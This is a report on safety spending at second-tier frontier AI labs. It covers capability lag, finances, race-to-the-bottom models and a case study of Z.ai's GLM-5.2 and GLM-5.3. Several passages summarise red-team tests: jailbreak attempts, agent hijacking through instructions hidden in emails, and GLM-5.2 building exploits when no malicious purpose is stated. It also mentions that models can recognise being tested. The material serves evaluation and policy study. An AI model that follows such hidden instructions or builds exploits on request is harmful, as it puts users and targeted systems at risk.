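# Safety Investment at Second-Tier Frontier AI Labs

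## Which labs are second-tier, and what safety work costs

Second-tier frontier AI labs are developers whose best models are some months behind those of the three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They usually have much smaller budgets. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models can help people do harm, for instance by finding ways to break into computer systems, and they can behave in ways their developers did not intend. Safety work is the effort to reduce these risks by testing a model, training it to refuse some requests, monitoring how people use it and sometimes holding back its release.

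A lab that trails by six months releases capabilities that the public has already had for six months, which is somewhat reassuring. But many trailing labs publish open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters. A lab cannot recall weights once it has published them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safety training. The significance of such a release depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A model three months behind the best closed one may still add risk if it is the strongest model a criminal can run without being monitored.

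This report covers nine developers that represent the range of second-tier labs. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese companies that publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and government testers have examined models from all three. Mistral, in France, works under the European Union's AI law. Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi each signed voluntary safety commitments and then published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The report includes xAI and the Chinese group Alibaba for comparison because both trail the leading labs but aren't short of money. If their safety records are as thin as those of poor labs, a lack of money can't fully explain why.

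### Trailing, short of money, or foreign

Trailing in capability, having little money or computing power, and being outside the United States are separate traits, though discussion of these labs tends to conflate them. Amazon is American and rich, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, though its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese and has a small fraction of Amazon's money. xAI is also American, and its parent SpaceX has enough computing capacity to rent some of it to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

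Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Cohere fit all three descriptions. Alibaba is foreign and trailing but owns a large cloud business. Naver and G42 are hard to classify because each is a big group with a modest model-building effort, so it is hard to tell from the group's accounts how much the model team can spend.

These three conditions could affect safety in different ways. Trailing the leading labs creates catch-up pressure, the incentive to move money, staff and time from safety work to capability and speed. A small budget limits what a lab can buy, whatever its incentives. A lab's location determines which laws apply to it and which chips it can get.

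### How far behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI models, has a method for turning test scores into a lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

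pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together, using the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any given task by ten. If one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has about a 91 per cent chance.

The lag is then the time between the release dates of models with similar ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and its estimated overall ability was about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which gives a lag of six months. A separate fit on cyber tasks alone put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which gives a lag of four months.

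The six-month gap is best read as an average over subjects where it has nearly closed and subjects where it is still wide. On three competition-mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored 95 per cent or more, so those tests barely separate them. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for its Mythos Preview. Answers to private tests can't leak into training data. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

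CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the race, so measurements from other sources are useful. Raschka used a different index and a simpler rule, which counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better since. At release, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

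Other estimates are less favorable to these labs. CAISI's tests from April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On cyber tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 further behind than CAISI had put GLM-5.2. The leaders may have pulled further ahead over the summer, or the two sets of tests may differ; the figures don't show which. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

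Second-tier labs trail the leading labs by two to eight months, depending on the model, the subject and the date of the comparison. These estimates use only public models, and the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real gap is probably longer.

### Money, computing power and staff

The three labs chosen as leaders still lead on capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. The financial gap between these labs and the second tier is much larger than a lag of a few months would suggest. The revenue figures below are estimates from the research firm Rhodium Group, relayed in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue*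 (2026). Annualised revenue means a recent month's revenue extended over a year. The computing figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90 per cent ranges, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. They cover only five developers, all in the American-led group.

| Developer | Home | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Computing power, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | $65 billion | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
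| OpenAI | United States | $40 billion | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Britain | part of Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| xAI | United States | part of SpaceX | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |
| Alibaba | China | $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai | China | $1.8 billion | – |
| Moonshot | China | $1.0 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | China | $0.5 billion | – |

These numbers are uncertain. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) reports on Epoch AI's estimates in the Chinese news article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, which gives DeepSeek about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's figure. Zhang also notes that Alibaba's number mostly reflects sales of model access and leaves out other AI business. Epoch AI warns against treating any single data point in *AI companies*, its database of such figures, as completely reliable.

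Z.ai has the best-documented finances of the small labs because it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan ($105 million by CAISI's conversion), and it spent more than four times that, 3.18 billion yuan, on research and development, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $142 million for the half-year, five times the year before. The $1.8 billion in the table implies $150 million a month, more than Z.ai took in during that entire half-year. The figure may well be right, since use of its platform grew more than fortyfold from the start of 2026, but it is an extrapolation from a very good recent period.

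Z.ai held 3.99 billion yuan (about $590 million) in cash at the end of June, enough to cover roughly a year of losses at the current rate. Its market value, however, rose from $7 billion at listing to $65 billion by mid-July, and private investors reportedly value DeepSeek at $74 billion. These labs are short of money only in comparison with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Z.ai spent $317 million on all its research and development in the first half of the year.

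Z.ai had 981 permanent employees in June. Their pay, including share awards, came to 482 million yuan over six months. That was less than a quarter of the company's research and development spending, so most of that spending went on things other than staff. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) lists rented computing power and a growing staff as main reasons for the 2025 rise in R&D spending. Computing power is also limited nationally. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level.

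### What a leading lab does before a release

Before a major release, a leading lab runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could act outside human control or give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework. Its staff also study the model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives users, and look for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes its test behaviour a weaker guide to normal use. Third-party evaluators, public or private bodies outside the lab, run their own tests. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their usual filters to see the full extent of their abilities. The lab also attacks its own safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals,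 filters and account monitoring. If the results are worrying, it may choose a staged release, giving access to selected partners first and the public later. The lab publishes a model card with the model, describing its abilities, tests and limits; OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, continues between releases and contributes to all of them.

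### What that costs a small lab

The safety tax is the usual term for the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a model safer. Much of it is fixed, because a model with ten thousand users needs the same biology test as one with a billion. A $10 million safety programme would take 1.6 per cent of Z.ai's research and development spending, at its early-2026 rate, but about 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on computing alone.

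**Staff** are the clearest fixed cost. Judging by its half-year accounts, Z.ai spent about $146,000 a year per employee. Twenty safety researchers at that rate would cost $2.9 million, less than 0.5% of its research and development spending. Good researchers would cost more than the average employee, but Z.ai could afford them even at three times that rate. Finding them may be harder than paying them. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that technical jobs at Chinese labs require 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs, and testing whether a model can help with weapons requires people who know those weapons.

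**Computing time for tests** is also a fixed cost for each model version tested, and it is fairly cheap. One standard test in CAISI's set has 489 software problems, each with a budget of 500,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), counting input tokens at a discount. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the whole test uses at most 245 million tokens and costs under $2,500. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a harder test, a simulated attack on a corporate network, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. That would cost up to $10,000 at the same price. A lab could run both tests a hundred times for about $1.2 million. Building the tests costs more than running them, since experts had to construct the network of about twenty machines by hand.

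**Outside experts** also cost money for each model, unless a government pays. CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers they rented, so the computing for that assessment cost Z.ai nothing. But they finished on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights.

**Safeguards that run on every request** cost more as use grows. Training a model to refuse is a one-off expense, but a filter that reads each question and answer adds an expense every time, and the cost of account monitoring rises with the number of accounts. Z.ai spent 622 million yuan serving its cloud customers in the first half of 2026. An additional filter that raised this by 5 per cent (again an assumption) would have cost 31 million yuan, or $4.6 million, and cut the gross margin on that business from 24.6 to 20.8 per cent. For a company with thin margins, this expense is harder to absorb than the safety team.

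Releasing open weights removes much of this cost, but it also removes much of the protection. Only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek, according to estimates that Zhang cites. The rest goes to other companies that host the same weights, and DeepSeek's filters don't run on their servers.

**Security of the weights**, meaning protection against theft, is mostly a fixed cost, because access controls, monitoring and hardened machines cost much the same however many customers a lab has. Even a lab that gives its weights away needs this security, because a staged release achieves little if someone steals the model in the first stage, and the lab may decide to withhold some models. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups combine rented cloud capacity with their own data centres, so the security of their weights depends partly on their cloud providers.

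**Delay** may be the largest cost of safety work for a second-tier lab, though it doesn't appear in any accounts. Z.ai released six versions of its GLM series in about eleven months, so a month of testing before each release would take up about half the time between releases. An extra month before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro would have raised the model's lag at release from 64 days to 94. Delay hurts leading labs too, but a lab that sells itself on being nearly as good as the best, and cheaper, has a product that loses value each week it waits.

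Given these figures, a small lab that does little testing can't easily blame the price of the tests. Limited time, a shortage of specialists and tight margins are more credible reasons.

### Spending and disclosure

All of these sums are estimates of what safety work would cost. Labs' actual spending on it is much harder to find because they seldom publish safety budgets. In its interim results, Z.ai attributes the rise in research and development spending to model training and gives no share for safety. The same document states, "From a commercial perspective, open-source and safety are not cost items." Wu and colleagues sorted job postings by product, place and experience. They did not count safety jobs, though the same postings could be used to do so.

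Even a published safety budget would be hard to interpret, because safety work and ordinary business overlap. Z.ai reports, under the heading of safety, that work with its models uncovered 2,436 software vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. This work is useful to the public, but it also demonstrates the cybersecurity service Z.ai is trying to sell, so an accountant could record the cost under either safety or business. The cost of training a model to follow instructions reliably is hard to classify for the same reason.

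So this report has to use published frameworks, model cards, test results and research papers as a proxy for spending. These can mislead in both directions, because a framework takes little effort to write and a lab that publishes one may test very little, while another lab may do safety work without publishing it, especially if it has few people to spare for writing it up in English. Test results with a stated method are stronger evidence than a promise to test, and outside tests are better still, because they don't depend on what the developer chose to publish. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai published no results on agent hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in the emails or documents a model reads. CAISI nonetheless found the model probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai worked on this without disclosing it or whether the resistance is a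 by-product of better training.

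## Why catching up might squeeze safety work, and why it might not

The argument that trailing labs will skimp on safety has four premises. First, safety work takes money and time. Second, a lab that releases late loses customers and investors. Third, when a model does serious harm, most of the harm falls on people outside the lab. Fourth, caution hurts a lab that is already behind more than it hurts the leader. If all four hold, a trailing lab that has to cut something will cut safety work first, because customers notice a weak model sooner than a skipped safety test.

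The first premise, that a company can't spend the same money on both moving faster and safety, is true almost by definition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, is built around this tradeoff, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's summary. But safety work can require little money, and the delay it causes is probably a bigger burden.

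The second premise is less secure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company gains by being first: patents or secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. A latecomer has advantages too, such as free use of the leader's research and a clearer view of the market and its rules, and the paper says these may outweigh the advantages of being first. A second-tier lab isn't first in any case, but it can lose its place among the followers. If Moonshot waits a month, DeepSeek or Z.ai may publish a better open model, and developers who want the best free weights will take that one. The same pressure returns with every release.

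Askell and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. A brake failure can injure pedestrians who never bought the car, and a company that doesn't pay for such injuries will spend too little on preventing them. The problem is worse with open weights, because the lab has no contract with the person who misuses the model and may never learn who it was.

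*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a disaster large enough to hurt the labs themselves wouldn't make everyone careful. In ordinary investment theory, a costlier mistake makes waiting more valuable. But when the winner takes a sizeable advantage, fear of coming second reduces that value, and the players in the paper's model go ahead however large the disaster is. A lab gains little safety by waiting if a rival will run the same risk anyway.

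Only the fourth premise is specific to trailing labs, and it isn't obviously true. A leading lab can use some of its lead to be more cautious, but it also risks losing that lead.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, simple enough to be solved on paper, in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

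The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by skipping all of them. That point seldom changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10, but it nearly always can if they range only up to 0.1.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The authors find the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, under three assumptions about what teams know.

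**No information.** No team knows any capability, even its own, so all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so

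s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en),

unless µ is at least *en*, in which case every team chooses total safety.

**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability *x*. Writing K = en − e + 1, the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/K, up to a maximum of 1.

Weaker teams are therefore less careful. A weak team is unlikely to win, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, while a slightly higher score greatly improves its small chance of winning. This result comes closest to the fourth premise. The overall risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when it is above.

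**Public information.** Everyone knows every capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to drop its own safety below *s* − Δ. That would give it a payoff of just under *s* − Δ, against *s*(1 − *e*) for letting the leader win. The leader can afford to raise its safety until the two are equal, so

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

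Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is above *e*, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

If two labs have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and µ and *e* are both 1, then with no information both choose a safety level of 0.5. The stronger lab wins, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With private information, K is 2, so the stronger lab chooses 0.45 and the weaker one 0.30. The stronger lab still wins, but the risk rises to 55 per cent. With public information, the stronger lab sees that it leads by only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can double its safety level to 0.6.

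The formulas average over all the capabilities the labs might have had. With µ still at 1, they give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and at least one of five is likely to be strong. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

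### How well the model fits second-tier labs

The public setting matches AI development most closely because developers publish their test scores. In that setting, the danger comes from the leader, which becomes less careful as a follower closes the gap, even if the follower never wins. The leading labs' retreat from their pledges to pause is consistent with this, though it could have other causes.

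The model is less informative about harm that followers cause themselves, because it has one prize and only the winner's precautions count. Second-tier labs release AI systems too. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the single prize, but in an extension of its two-state model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. A state with a lower score can also win by luck. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

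They also overturn part of the finding about ignorance. Unless small leads are nearly certain to decide the race, public information is safer than private information. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra competition between rivals who learn they are close. By that reasoning, a lab eight months behind might compete less than a lab two months behind.

Enmity is hard to measure, but one DeepSeek researcher has expressed it publicly. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, who writes kernels (the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on chips), published a blog post that Irene Zhang translated in part in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). He wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off or sabotaged training, and concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu was mourning the loss of his own craft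 to AI, so the post isn't evidence that DeepSeek skips tests. But he also wrote that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. This attitude corresponds to a high *e* in the model. Park Jeong-min (박정민) reports in the Korean article *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (2026) that Liu added a day later that these were only his personal views.

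### When safety has a price

In the 2013 model every team gives up the same amount of score for a unit of safety, and nobody has a budget. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make labs buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. If a lab puts Xₚ into performance and Xₛ into safety, it gets

performance p = B·Xₚ^β and safety s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ.

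Here *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how fast each kind of work improves with more computing. The important term is θ, the size of the safety tax. When θ is high, a more capable model is much harder to make safe. Each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The safety level *s* is the odds that the lab causes no disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of no disaster.

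Doubling a lab's computing power without changing how it is split multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the doubling raises that chance to 83 per cent. If θ is 2, it cuts the chance to 74 per cent, because the model's abilities outgrow the effort to control them. For identical labs, according to the paper, more expensive computing power makes the race safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

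A poor lab isn't automatically more dangerous, and more money wouldn't automatically make it safer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, when the safety tax is high, subsidizing the weaker lab narrows the gap and leads both labs to cut corners, so subsidizing the stronger lab does more good. When the tax is low, subsidizing the stronger lab can backfire by leaving the weaker one further behind and pushing it to cut corners. The outcome is reliably safe only if the subsidy is so large that rivals practically can't compete. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many sets of values but did not prove them. The model's only input is computing power, while second-tier labs seem to be at least as short of specialists and time.

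### A fixed bill and two budgets

Neither model includes fixed costs, which are the most obvious reason to expect less safety work at a small lab. A hypothetical test programme that employs 15 specialists at $200,000 each and spends $1 million on computing and $1 million on outside experts would cost $5 million a year.

| | Lab with a $100 million budget | Lab with a $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
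| Cost of the programme | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of budget | 5% | 0.05% |
| What 1% of the budget would buy | a fifth of the programme | 20 such programmes |

A small lab that pays for the whole programme spends 5 per cent of its budget on it, but gets only a twentieth as much safety work as a large lab that spends 1 per cent. Comparing the two only by share of budget, or only by amount of safety work, therefore makes one of them look better than it should.

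Five per cent is a significant sacrifice for a company that is losing money. But several second-tier labs, including Z.ai, are well above $100 million, so the fixed-cost argument applies better to the smallest developers than to the Chinese labs nearest the frontier.

### Copying the leaders' methods

Leading labs publish much of what they learn about safety, and followers can use it for free. A follower can use a leading lab's safety framework as a template, run public test sets, and use known methods to train its models to refuse harmful requests. Askell and colleagues list this free use of a leader's research as one advantage of coming later.

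A lab can copy another lab's safety tests, but it still has to run them on each new model. That takes weeks, and it requires biologists to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Filtering every request also costs money, however well known the method is.

Cheaper safety may also fail to make anyone safer. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this problem, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how it works. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every company. A company can keep its model unchanged and enjoy the lower risk, or it can build a more powerful model that brings the risk back to its original level. Economists call the second response risk compensation. Competition strengthens it, and in the model it can cancel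 the whole safety benefit.

But the effect depends on how careful the company already is. A careless company already builds the most powerful model it can, so better safety methods give it little room to increase performance further. Modeling Cooperation points out that better safety methods always reduce risk for such a company. If a second-tier lab does almost nothing about safety, free methods from the leaders should help it more than they would help a cautious lab. They would have to be very cheap or very easy to adopt, though, since a careless lab won't go to much trouble for them.

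### How much a trailing model adds

Trailing labs have a further reply: their models add little to what the public can already use, so heavy testing would be wasted effort.

Whether this is right depends on how people could already get the same capability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out a cyberattack beyond their skill. The best open model already available would let 20 of them succeed. A lab now publishes weights that would let 60 succeed.

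- If a leading lab already sells an equally capable model with no effective safeguards, 60 could succeed anyway, and the new release adds nothing.
- If the leading lab sells that model with filters and account monitoring, so that only 25 could succeed, the new release adds 35.
- If the leading lab gives the model only to vetted partners, the public still has just the older open model, and the new release adds 40.

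In the last two cases, the months of lag don't reduce the harm by themselves, because the open release is the first time anyone can use the capability without supervision. The lag helps if defenders use the time well. For example, partners with early access to a model that finds software flaws may fix many of those flaws before the open version arrives, in which case fewer than 60 attackers would succeed.

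The argument therefore gets weaker as leading labs get more careful. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from July 2026, discussed what would happen if a Chinese lab matched Anthropic's Mythos, and whether Beijing has any mechanism to catch such a model before the lab releases its weights. A lab in that position can't tell what its own release would add by comparing its model with the leader's restricted one.

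The reply has a second weakness, which Liu's post also shows. Each lab can argue that another lab will publish something similar within weeks, so its own release adds only a few weeks of exposure. Each may be right, but if they all reason this way, no lab holds back and the public gets the capability as early as possible. A lab that relies on marginal risk should at least compare its model with what an ordinary user could get on the day of release, safeguards included, which requires testing its own model.

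### Customers, law and reputation

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. The same forces could protect safety work at a small AI lab, but none would protect it completely.

Customers will pay for safety if they can see it. A bank can measure how well a model writes code, but it can't easily tell whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, and it wouldn't be the main victim if the model did. Customers do care whether a model leaks their data or obeys instructions hidden in an email, so the market should reward work on those problems first. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models. Thin safety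 reports evidently didn't prevent that, although some users may have run their own tests.

Liability law gives the weakest incentive to the labs that can least afford safety work. Askell and colleagues note that a company can't lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $50 billion of damage, which makes the expected damage $50 million. A lab with $500 billion in assets that must pay for all of the damage has reason to spend up to $50 million on removing the risk. A lab with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million, and on these figures it wouldn't even pay for the $5 million test programme. Rules that require tests before release don't have this flaw, as long as someone enforces them.

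A lab's reputation depends on what outsiders find out about it, and a government tester or a journalist can embarrass a lab that would otherwise have heard no complaints. This pressure may be growing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. Employees matter too, because many of them care about the effects of their work, and a lab with a small staff needs to keep its good ones.

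### What happened at airlines

Airlines are a useful comparison because their product can kill people and their profits and accidents are both on record. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the operating margins (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue) of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accident rates the following year, adjusting for flight length, experience, foreign routes and general improvements in safety. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4 per cent lower accident rate, or about 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

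That estimate is barely statistically significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years. Differences between airlines that last for decades can't explain why the same airline has more accidents after a bad year. Without this comparison, profit and safety might be linked only because good managers are good at both, even if money had no effect.

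The link was strongest at the smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. Accidents were too rare to confirm the difference. Reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 did confirm it, but such reports depend partly on how willing an airline is to file them. Rose suggests that big airlines may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely.

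A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. It found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a news release from BYU (Brigham Young University). The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. This suggests that airlines that can nearly reach their targets are riskier. A lab that is one good release away from the top of the open-model rankings may be in a similar position.

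The comparison is loose. Airlines had a strong safety regulator throughout, and a crash kills the airline's own customers, so they had better incentives to be careful than most AI labs do. Their accident figures still worsened under financial pressure. But a second-tier AI lab can lose a lot of money while investors keep it well supplied with cash, whereas Rose's airlines depended much more on their earnings.

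### Predictions for the cases

The explanations for weak safety work lead to different expectations, and the records of the nine developers can separate them to some extent.

1. If lack of money is the main cause, poor labs should do the cheap things, such as writing a framework, and leave out the expensive ones, such as expert-built biology tests. xAI and Alibaba should do clearly more than the poor labs.
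2. If catch-up pressure is the main cause, the work that takes time should suffer most, whatever the lab's budget. Testing should be thinnest when a rival's release is close, and labs should seldom postpone their own. Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights would count against this explanation if concern about safety was the reason.
3. If law and outside scrutiny matter more than either, labs with similar budgets should differ according to where they operate and who examines them. They should do what a rule requires or a tester checks, and not much else.
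4. If labs take marginal risk seriously, they should compare each model with what the public can already use, and hold back weights that go well beyond it. A lab that publishes everything at once, without making the comparison, isn't acting on the argument even if it uses it in public.

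## Z.ai: a delayed open release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. On 14 August it announced a successor, GLM-5.3, but withheld the weights for about two weeks because the model had become better at attacking software than the company expected. The two models share a base and were announced two months apart, so their releases allow a fairly clean comparison of how a small lab behaves before and after it notices a dangerous capability.

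### GLM-5.2: weights in June, tests in July

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding scores but no results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. Security researchers took an interest within days. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost, and that researchers worried it would make automated hacking cheap.

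CAISI supplied the missing results on 8 July. Its main cyber test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can and earns credit for up to 16 capabilities, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available credit, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. GLM-5.2 also solved 39.3 per cent of a set of hard hacking puzzles, while the three American models solved between 48 and 71 per cent.

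CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which nobody states a malicious purpose and the model works on building an attack for up to 300 turns. The model therefore helps criminals who present the job as engineering, as well as security teams, who often have to do the same work.

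GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. The test measured willingness to answer and level of detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested each model's safeguards in the form an ordinary user would encounter. The American models kept their outer filters, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's servers with only the refusals it had learned in training, because a downloaded copy has no outer filter. GLM-5.2 might have done better on Z.ai's own service. But it might do much worse if someone removed the refusals from its weights, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

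GLM-5.2's best result was its resistance to hijacking. None of 31 public attacks worked on it, but a program that kept devising new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the American closed models.

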